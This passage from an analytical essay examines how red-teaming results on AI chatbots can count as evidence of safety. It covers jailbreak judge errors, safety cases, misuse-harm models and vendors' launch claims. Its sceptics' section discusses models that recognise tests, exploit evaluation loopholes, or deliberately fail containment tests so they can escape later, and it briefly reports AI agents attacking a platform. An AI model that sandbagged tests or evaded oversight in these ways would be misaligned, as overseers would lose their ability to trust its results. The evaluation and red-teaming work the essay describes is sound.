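| Harmless replies the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46 per cent | 60 per cent |

A company that replaced B with A could announce a fall of 14 percentage points in its measured attack success rate without having made anything safer. If it knew the judge's two error rates for each system, it could solve the equation for α and recover the true rate of 50 per cent for both. To measure those error rates, people have to check a sample of replies from each system. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies rarely report such checks.

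In practice, the choice of judge can reverse a ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), who scored one jailbreak with two judges. Under a rule-based judge, its success rate was 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, it was 64 per cent on Haiku and 36 per cent on Sonnet.

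*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two collections of replies that people had already labelled. The best judge, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 per cent of the 400 replies in the first collection and 95.2 per cent of the 330 in the second, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 per cent. The creators of JADES had assembled the first collection, which might have favoured it, but the creators of a rival judge had assembled the second. The weakest judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5 per cent of the second collection, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successful attacks were failures according to those labels.

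Even the lowest of these error rates is a problem when testing a well-defended system. If the chatbot never gave a harmful reply, a judge with a false positive rate of 5.8 per cent would still report an attack success rate of about 5.8 per cent. The figure would probably be lower for a chatbot that refuses plainly, because plain refusals are easy to judge. But a drop in the reported rate from 6 per cent to 4 per cent between versions could still come entirely from the judge's errors.

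*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its researchers attacked four openly available models and had people label 6,642 of the replies. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used automated judges did little better than chance. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that judges get right. The result shows that judges are poor at catching one another's false alarms, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong overall.

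Both studies tested the HarmBench classifier as a judge. It agreed with people on 88.3 per cent of Mu's first collection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, its accuracy on replies to unaltered requests was 45 per cent for one model and 58 per cent for another. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the replies it scores, so a company can't assume that a published figure holds for a new model.

Judge errors inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N randomly changes the characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Each reply gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm, and one is enough for the attack to count as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies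 that people had found harmful. That correction is rough, because a request with many flagged replies is more likely to have produced at least one harmful answer than a request with a single flagged reply. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

### When the exemption for discovery lapses

None of this applies to a tester who shows only that the chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such existence proofs, and accept that some red teaming can't and shouldn't produce measurements.

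This supports the discovery defence only until a developer publishes a success rate to show that its new version is safer. The developer is then using red teaming as measurement. If critics object that it gave attackers fewer tries against the new version, it can't reply that red teaming is only for discovery. Chouldechova and colleagues apply their argument most directly to rates that people might try to compare, "justifiably or not". Even a developer that publishes a rate without drawing a comparison should report how it was produced, since readers are likely to compare it with the previous one.

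To support the claim that version B is safer than version A, the chatbot's developer would need to choose requests that represent the harm it cares about and that engineers hadn't used to train version B. It would need to give attackers the same access and number of tries against each version, and have people check the judge's accuracy on both. It would also need to run enough trials to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

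### Finding and measuring at Microsoft

Microsoft assigns discovery and measurement to different teams. In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (2024), an article for the company, Ray explains that the red team sends each problem it finds to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which assesses how much of a threat it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise leave standard benchmarks to partner teams.

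Microsoft gives its customers the same advice. *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* describes red teaming as "not a replacement for systematic measurement" and recommends a first round of manual attacks before any measurement. It also asks red teams to make clear in their reports that examples of a harm don't indicate how widespread it is.

The separation between red teaming and measurement is less strict in practice. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that automated testing at scale helps red teams estimate how likely a failure is, which is a form of measurement. However, their case studies describe how systems could fail or be misused and give no success rates.

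The separation largely disappears in Microsoft's commercial tools. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a product that uses PyRIT, the red team's toolkit, to attack a customer's system automatically, calculate success rates and "track safety improvements". The product's documentation, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, calls the attack success rate the "key metric" for assessing risk. It suggests using the tool to compare models and pick the safest for a task, and offers a scorecard to help customers decide whether a system is ready to deploy, which is assurance. It defines the rate as the share of attacks that succeed, but Chouldechova and colleagues, also at Microsoft, point out that published rates usually count goals achieved.

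It is fine to use one tool for both discovery and assurance. A customer who runs the same scan on two versions holds more conditions constant than many of the jailbreak studies did. Microsoft lists the product's limits, including false positives, results that can vary between runs, and synthetic data that don't represent real use, and recommends reviewing results before acting on them. The customer still has to find out whether the judge errs equally on both versions, but can read the scorecard without doing so.

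Attack success rates are hard to compare when models are tested under different conditions. In a test posted on Microsoft's community site, a developer attacked the same application running on three models and reported success rates of 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 2 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 12.5 per cent for a smaller model, Hermes 3. GPT-4o mini ran on Microsoft's cloud service, where a content filter blocked many of the attacks before the model could answer, while the other two models ran on other software. The developer disclosed the filtering and expected GPT-4o mini to score 0 per cent without it as well. That may be right, but the test can't show how much of the difference came from the models.

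## How adversarial tests can support a case for safety

Even after accurately measuring its chatbot's attack success rate, a company still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose testers got useful answers to 4 per cent of the forbidden chemistry questions. That might be acceptable if few people want a nerve agent and each would need hundreds of answers to make one, but it would be terrible if one answer were enough. The discovery defence doesn't help with this decision. But the same attacks can serve both discovery and assurance if the company works out what it wants to conclude from them and what else it would need to know.

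### Safety cases

Reasoning of this kind belongs in a safety case, a format that engineers in safety-critical industries have long used (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the British Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

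A safety case consists of a claim, some evidence and an argument that connects them. For the chatbot, the claim might be that releasing it adds less than a stated amount to the harm we should expect from chemical weapons each year. The evidence might be that 20 skilled testers attacked it for three months and never got a usable synthesis. The argument would give reasons to think that real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, that they will face the same filters, and that they can't do much harm without a synthesis. A company that announces only that 20 experts attacked its chatbot for three months has given the evidence but not the claim or the argument.

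Attacks on safeguards matter only if the model could do harm without those safeguards. If a model knows too little chemistry to help anyone do harm, its developer can argue that this inability makes it safe, and needs capability elicitation rather than jailbreaks to support the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates these inability cases from cases for models with dangerous abilities, where the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

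### Confidence as the removal of doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that a passed test is meaningful only when someone can say which reason for doubt it removes, so not every passed test adds confidence in a system. Their approach, which engineers now call eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon's idea that a claim is justified only as far as people have ruled out reasons for doubting it. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015), Goodenough defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

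Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a medical device with a keypad for entering settings. The manufacturer claims that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. Experts have reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six reasons why this evidence might not be enough. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or done the review badly. The logs may be inaccurate, or there may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity. The users or the conditions in the trials may have been unusual.

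In the example, the manufacturer removes the first four doubts but not the last two. Goodenough and colleagues write this as 4|6, read as "four out of six". The notation is meant to show readers which doubts remain, and it doesn't mean that the claim is two-thirds likely to be true. The two doubts that remain for the keypad are also hard to remove for a chatbot, since testers may be unlike attackers and a test may be unlike real use.

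A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence or the step from one to the other. Applied to the chatbot, the three kinds look like this:

| Kind of doubt | Example for the chatbot | How the company could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim is false | A universal jailbreak exists | Skilled testers search and find none, or engineers repair what they find and the testers attack again |
| Undermining: the evidence is wrong | The testers attacked an earlier version | Records show that the tested version is the one for release |
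| Undercutting: the evidence is right but doesn't support the claim | The testers would have missed a jailbreak even if there was one | The same testers find the weakness in a positive control |

If a red team finds a universal jailbreak, the company has a reason to reject its own safety claim, while a competent search that finds none removes a reason for doubt. The company can't know the result beforehand, so an exercise planned only for discovery may produce a null result that nobody can use. Red teamers can also attack the safety argument itself, for instance by asking whether someone could do serious harm without a full synthesis.

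A company could abuse the count of doubts by listing 50 trivial ones, removing them all and reporting 50|51, when the remaining doubt is that its testers were incompetent. Goodenough and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the total matters less than the doubts that remain. But the count omits any doubt that nobody has thought of. Goodenough describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, whereas the earlier paper concedes that people can always raise more. In practice, they stop when further doubts no longer seem credible, and a company that wants to launch is poorly placed to make that judgment alone.

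### From testers' time to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use red teaming in a full safety case. The developer and its AI assistant are hypothetical. Without safeguards, the assistant could help people do large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths per year. It considers only novice attackers, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice who spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm counts as having made an attempt.

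The developer has specialists write requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get these requests answered, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unguarded model's. For each red teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. An attack success rate leaves out this time, which may be what deters a novice.

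Some safeguards, such as account bans, are awkward to test this way because banned testers would spend their time opening new accounts. Instead, the developer tells testers when their suspicious requests would have got them banned and adds time to their score. To find out how much to add, a separate team tries to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the result for methods that would be illegal to try. The developer then combines the testers' curves into an estimate of *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

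Next the developer estimates how much harm this delay prevents. The expected harm per year is:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, so the integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the harm that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world without it uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, apparently by mistake.)

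The red team's result affects only *p*(*t*). Let *U*(*t*) be the chance of success after time *t* with the unguarded assistant, *G*(*t*) the chance with the guarded one, and *Q* the number of requests a novice makes per day. Then:

*G(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q)*

With the unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. The novice needs *E*(*r*) more days to make the same progress with the guarded one.

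In a hypothetical example, ten novices a year try to make a chemical weapon. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90, and their chance of success rises in proportion to the time they spend. With an unguarded chatbot, each novice makes one request a day. The red team finds that getting a request past the safeguards takes two extra days, so each request takes three days. A novice who works for 90 days with the guarded chatbot therefore gets only as far as he would have in 30 days with the unguarded one.

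| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.1 per cent | 0.3 per cent | 0.02 |
| Unguarded chatbot | 2 per cent | 6 per cent | 0.40 |
| Guarded chatbot | 0.7 per cent | 2 per cent | 0.13 |

The safeguards prevent two-thirds of the successes, but the chatbot still adds about 0.11 per year, or one every nine years. If the company had set its limit at 0.05, it could not release the chatbot until its engineers made each request take nearly five extra days instead of two.

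Red teaming continues after release. The testers can use any jailbreaks that appear on social media or black markets, as a novice could. If the new results suggest that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak while novices were at different stages of their attempts. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice still had a lot of work to do even with the jailbreak.

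In this scheme, each new jailbreak is both a discovery and an update to the estimate of risk. Training the safeguards on the testers' attacks could still distort that estimate, because the safeguards may then stop only those testers. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the developer use the attacks only for the routine patching that it will also do after release.

### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

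Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their model of harm:

- A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant.
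- They make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from more.

The simulation of a sudden jailbreak requires three more assumptions. The first is that once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like the unguarded assistant. The second is that a novice's further progress depends only on how far he has got and which assistant he is using. The third is that news of the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when.

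Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the six assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. That is harder for some assumptions than for others. The harm is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If 100 novices a year tried to make a chemical weapon instead of ten, the guarded chatbot in the example would add more than one success per year, even though the red team's result would be the same. Experts have to estimate both the number of attempts and the damage, and red teaming can't correct those estimates if they are wrong.

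The assumption about news of a jailbreak is also doubtful. A widely reported jailbreak might well attract people who had not been planning anything. The three months in the simulation would then shrink, possibly to less than the month the developer has allowed itself.

The two-week minimum excludes some harms. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. In their safety case, the developer also claims that its assistant can seriously raise risk only by helping novices along one particular route, and bases this claim on experts' reading of capability tests. The calculation would leave out the risk from a trained chemist who needed the assistant's help with only one difficult step.

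The developer has much better support for its claim that the testers are at least as capable as the novices. It hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and drops those who do much worse than the others. None of the contractors own shares in the company, since a shareholder might not want to delay a launch. They know as much about the safeguards as an attacker would and have a similar budget.

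Several other claims in the example are supported only by "expert assessment", including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's assumptions and numbers are conservative. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the experts' estimates as on the red team. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think that it is generally better than having no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every estimate as cautious as possible may end up "crying wolf". The model's main advantage may be that a critic who thinks the chatbot is too dangerous to release can say which number she disputes and how much it changes the result.

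### Estimating what testers have not found

Before relying on a red team's results, a company would also like to know how much more the team would find if it carried on. Software testers have a way to estimate this for fuzzing, in which software feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what goes wrong. In *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme compares a tester to an ecologist surveying butterflies. The ecologist can't count the species she has never seen, but if she has seen many species only once, she has probably missed others.

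The calculation uses a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking. The chance that the next test session finds a new type of failure is about *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent sessions so far and *f*₁ is the number of failure types seen in exactly one of them. Suppose a red team runs 400 independent sessions with the chatbot and sees 12 types of failure in exactly one session each. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/400, or 3 per cent.

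To see why this works, pick one of the 400 sessions at random and ask whether it turned up anything that the other 399 did not. If the 12 types came from 12 different sessions, the answer is yes for 12 sessions out of 400. The next session is in almost the same position with respect to the 400 before it. More formally, let *pᵢ* be the probability that failure type *i* turns up in a session. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is:

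*Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹*

This is also the expected number of new types that one more session would find after *n* − 1 sessions. If a session can find several new types, the chance of finding at least one is a little lower than this number.

If a million customers then used the chatbot exactly as the testers did, up to about 30,000 of their sessions would involve a type of failure that no tester had seen. The estimate doesn't show how many types there are, because the 3 per cent could come from ten types that each turn up in 0.3 per cent of sessions, or from 3,000 types that each turn up in 0.001 per cent. It also doesn't show how serious they are, since an odd insult and a nerve-agent recipe each count as one type. The estimate depends on how the team sorts its findings. If every rewording of a jailbreak counts as a new type, far more types will be seen only once, so the team should settle its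 categories before it starts. If the testers have found no failures at all, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic, and the rule of three is a better guide.

The estimate fails if the next session isn't like the earlier ones. A jailbreak that turns up in one of 100,000 test sessions may turn up in every session run by people who have read about it online. Attackers also look for the worst failures, so they don't encounter each failure at the same rate as testers do.

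Adaptation can mislead the testers too. If they share tips, others soon repeat each new trick, so fewer types have been found in only one session. The estimate then falls even though nobody has searched more widely. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports a related problem with fuzzing tools that learn from earlier inputs and get better at finding errors. The standard estimates substantially understated the remaining risk when applied to these tools.

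In a safety case, the Good-Turing estimate can help show that the testers didn't stop too soon, but it can't rule out that different people would find something else.

### What institutions ask for

AISI's *Principles for Safeguard Evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps, which Clymer and colleagues follow in their example. A developer first states what its safeguards have to achieve, including who the attacker is and what harm they might do. It then describes the safeguards, evaluates them and finally assembles the evidence into an argument that they are sufficient. Much of the advice on how to choose, pay and equip red teamers also comes from AISI. Clymer and colleagues' paper has six authors, three of whom worked at AISI, so the example is a good guide to how a developer could apply the principles but not independent support for them.

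Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must include open-ended testing when they evaluate models with systemic risk, to look for behaviour they did not expect. They must also justify in writing why they consider the remaining risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code thus requires both discovery and assurance. Goodenough and colleagues similarly recommend stating what would defeat a justification.

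Some developers have treated inconclusive tests as a reason for caution rather than reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for an earlier stage, the training of its models. On 29 September 2026, after its AI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover deployment. They recommend using partly trained models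 to attack the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain models during training. They also recommend that developers track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this recognition would block further progress.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. On 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed that developers across the industry should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but outsiders can check whether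 a developer has met it only if they can see the claims, the evidence and the remaining doubts.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics can accept this reasoning and still doubt that it works for the worst harms, because catastrophes may be so rare that no feasible number of clean results would provide much evidence about them. Kaur suggests that if researchers could calculate the most confidence each kind of evidence can contribute, a safety case would be unsound if its stated confidence exceeded the total. But she isn't sure the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative judgments.

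Clymer and colleagues avoid part of this problem. In their argument, the developer has to show only that jailbreaks take long enough to deter novices, not that they are vanishingly rare. But to turn that time into expected harm, the developer needs to know how many novices will try, how long they will persist and how often they will succeed. Experts have to estimate these numbers from few past cases. A sceptic can fairly object that this moves the uncertainty about rare events from the red team's results to the experts' estimates.

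Another objection is that nobody knows who the attackers will be. The users of a popular chatbot far outnumber any red team, and only one of them needs to find and post a universal jailbreak. Something similar happened on a small scale when experts broke one of Anthropic's systems after bounty hunters had failed to. Continued testing and quick repairs are a reasonable answer when a company runs the model on its own computers, but they don't help once it has published the weights. Clymer and colleagues leave such models out of their example.

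The last objection concerns models that behave differently when people test them. Bengio and colleagues report that models have also become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Kaur points out that a model that behaves differently under test could undermine a large collection of tests at once. If the model detects that it is being tested and adopts a single policy of behaving well, every result reflects that policy, and a thousand results can reveal no more about its other behaviour than the policy itself does. She presents this argument as plausible but not proven.

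Clymer and colleagues give two main reasons for setting this worry aside in their example. First, if a model secretly had its own goals, they would be unlikely to include helping novices do large-scale harm. Second, the models of the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The second reason has become weaker since 2025, as models have got better at recognising tests, but the first is still persuasive for jailbreaks, where the danger comes from the user.

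It is much less persuasive for tests of containment. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents the company has isolated them from. If a model had the goal of escaping later, failing this test on purpose would help it do so. Its developer would see the same null result whether the sandbox was secure or the model was failing deliberately. OpenAI sensibly monitors models' actions and reasoning as well, but it then needs evidence that the monitoring works.

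### When a red-team result can count towards assurance

A reproduced failure that contradicts the claim belongs in the safety case however haphazardly the testers found it. The company then has to repair the fault and test again, or weaken the claim. A null result or a low success rate should count in the company's favour only if it meets stricter conditions:

1. The company stated the claim, the threat model and the results that would count against it before testing began. Kaur recommends registering these in advance, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards.
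2. The testers attacked the version for release, or one with weaker protection. They had at least as much skill, time, money and access as the attackers in the threat model, and they stood to gain by succeeding.
3. The company reports how many independent campaigns the testers ran, how many succeeded, and how often the same testers succeeded against a positive control. People have checked a sample of the judge's verdicts.
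4. There is a reason to think that the model behaves in real use as it did in the test. The reason has to suit the failure in question, since one that is good enough for jailbreaks may not be good enough for escapes.
5. The company says where it got the numbers that red teaming can't supply, such as how many people will attempt the harm, and how far the conclusion would change if they were wrong.
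6. Testing continues after release, and the company has said which findings would lead it to restrict access or withdraw the claim.

A company could run an excellent red-teaming exercise and still have too little evidence about some harms, because they may be too rare for any feasible number of null results to rule out. Kaur has written a reporting template for developers to complete before they use a null result in a safety case, with an entry for such harms. She wants developers to state there that null results can't support the claim, and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

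## Which launch claims red teaming supports

Most people who use a new model never see a safety case. They learn about its safety from launch communications, which are all the developer's public statements at a release, from the system card to an executive's television interview. Premise 4 of the discovery defence, that the people who use red teaming do not offer it as certification, is about these statements.

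The main example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The company had described its precautions two days earlier in *Path to Astra* (2026). On launch day it published an announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a long technical document, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and a short summary for general readers, *Safety overview* (2026). Together, these texts contain seven kinds of claims. The third column below gives a judgment, not based on a survey, of what a casual reader could easily conclude.

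| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a reader may infer | Does red teaming alone support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort: "testers spent N hours" | Records of the time | The search was thorough | Yes, but only the hours |
| Finding: "testers found X" | A reproducible failure | They found most of what matters | Yes |
| Repair: "we fixed X" | New attacks on the repaired version, including variations | The weakness is gone | Only if testers attacked again |
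| Bounded null: "these testers found no universal jailbreak in N hours" | The testers' skill and access, the number of campaigns, a positive control | There isn't one | Yes, as worded |
| Comparison: "our most robust model" | The same goals, tries and judging for each model | It is safer in every way | Only if the company ran it as a measurement |
| Threshold: "does not reach our high-risk level" | Tests of what the model can do | It isn't dangerous | No |
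| Unqualified safety: "safe to release" | A full safety case | Nobody need worry | No |

### Hours, findings and repairs

When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 5,000 hours of red teaming with partners that included the American and British government testing institutes. Five specialists working full time for six months could reach that total, as could 500 people working ten hours each, and the two groups would probably find different things. Even an accurate total can mislead readers if they take it as a measure of how much was tested. A developer can prevent this by also reporting what the testers tried and what they found.

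For Astra, the equivalent figure measures machine time. OpenAI estimates in the system card that one part of its automated red teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours, equal to running a single A100, a common AI chip, for almost 23 years. The estimate, which OpenAI calls a partial accounting, covers only the computing Astra needed to answer, not the computing used by the models that attacked it. OpenAI also points out that better attackers get more testing out of the same computing budget. A smaller figure could therefore mean a better search, which is a good reason not to treat GPU-hours as a measure of thoroughness.

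Two other facts in the same passage are better evidence of the quality of the testing. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming was done with access to Astra's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before it answers) and to the internal rules that its safeguards apply, neither of which an outside attacker would have. The searches also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

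That last statement is a finding, and red teaming is enough to support it. OpenAI does not publish the jailbreaks, so outsiders have to trust its report of them, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product.

In the same sentence of the card, OpenAI makes the repair claim, writing that it "implemented mitigations" for the new jailbreaks. It adds that it is still testing the mitigations against new and adapted attacks, and gives no results. This suggests that its engineers have acted on the problem but don't yet know how well the mitigations work.

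The evidence is better for older jailbreaks. OpenAI retested known cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that requires a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Testing variations addresses the concern that a repair blocked only the original wording. However, a jailbreak that drew out useful but incomplete help might not have counted as a success.

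### What four outside firms did not find

OpenAI also hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted only if it got Astra to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid. The testers then measured how much of its ability Astra kept, because a jailbroken model is less of a threat if it has become incompetent. According to the card, the firms identified "no jailbreaks that met these criteria" during the testing.

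This is a fairly well-written bounded null, limited to particular testers, a particular period and a stated definition of success. The firms had attacked OpenAI's earlier models and could see which stage of the safeguards blocked each attempt, so their search was more demanding than any a customer could carry out. But the account omits how many hours the firms spent, how many independent campaigns they ran, and how often they succeed against a system known to be weak. OpenAI could have supplied a rough positive control by reporting the same firms' results on an earlier system that turned out to have such jailbreaks. Anthropic gave more detail about the first test of its Constitutional Classifiers, which lets outsiders calculate how little that test's null result ruled out.

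Four firms found nothing, but OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks, so the firms' results alone give the wrong idea of Astra. OpenAI is open about this, writing in the card that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this type and that it aims to make finding them slow and expensive. This is a strong statement of the purpose that supporters of the discovery defence see in red teaming.

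### "Significantly more robust"

OpenAI is more confident in the summary for general readers, where it writes that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites red teaming as part of the evidence for this comparison, describing it as "our program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation".

For part of the comparison, OpenAI ran a fixed set of attacks on both models with the product's filters switched off. The table gives the share of attacks each model refused.

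| Subject of the attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 per cent | 97.3 per cent |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 per cent | 98.2 per cent |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 per cent | 94.7 per cent |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 per cent | 98.3 per cent |
| Cyber | 59.0 per cent | 91.5 per cent |

The gaps are very large, but OpenAI designed the test to be hard on the older model. It had told attacking models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI says in the card that the older models' low scores are expected and do not represent real use. It also took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This checks whether Astra had merely learned to recognise its training attacks, but it still leaves Sol at a disadvantage.

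OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests and Sol refuses 59 per cent, but it does not mention that the prompts were aimed at earlier models.

Other tests suggest that the improvement is real, though smaller than the table implies. OpenAI used automated attackers that change their approach after each reply in a conversation, so they are not tied to the weaknesses of an older model. Astra did better than its predecessors against these too. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. With 15 attempts per scenario for each model, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol. However, the attacks came from contests held earlier in the year, so they may also have favoured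 the newer model.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3 per cent compared with Sol's 99 per cent. A company that calls a model more robust should report both figures, because a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent on the first.

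The evidence supports the claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better than Sol did on several tests. It doesn't show how much better Astra would do against attackers who had studied it for as long as others had studied Sol.

Other developers make similar comparisons with less supporting evidence in the announcement. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it called the model "our most secure model yet" and said it had undergone the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model. Placing these claims together encourages readers to treat the testing effort as proof of the comparison. DeepSeek was more modest about R1. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Readers can check a claim that a model is about as safe as a named rival, and they are unlikely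 to mistake it for a guarantee.

### Crossing a threshold, and staying below one

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models, sets capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

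This claim depends on tests of what Astra can do, and has little to do with whether anyone can get past its safeguards. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

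Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, looked less alarming in one respect. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes Irregular's tests on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, and according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI was right to do so, because it had seen such attacks succeed, and Irregular's results don't change that. How many systems count as "many" is a matter of judgment.

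A claim that a model stays below a threshold is harder to support, because it depends on what testers did not see. OpenAI treats Astra as below the Critical level in biology. In one new test, Astra predicted how mutations would change the behaviour of a human protein, and scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. In another, it predicted which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals, and scored 0.45 at best against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI also tested versions of the model that it had trained not to refuse, so refusals alone don't explain the low scores.

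But OpenAI chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, calls choosing them "difficult", and expects to change them. The tasks are also only stand-ins for designing a dangerous pathogen. So although Astra did score below OpenAI's threshold, it would be a much bigger claim to say that Astra can't help anyone design a pathogen, and red teaming the safeguards could not show whether that is true.

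Anthropic handled the same uncertainty well in May 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4, it announced stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse. It said it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, but had not established that it did. Customers can see from such a statement that the company has chosen to err on the side of caution, and a journalist who shortens it cannot easily turn it into a reassurance.

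### "Sufficient" for release

The strongest claims are about the decision to release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our Preparedness Framework". It reports in the system card that its leaders judged them "sufficient for Astra's public launch".

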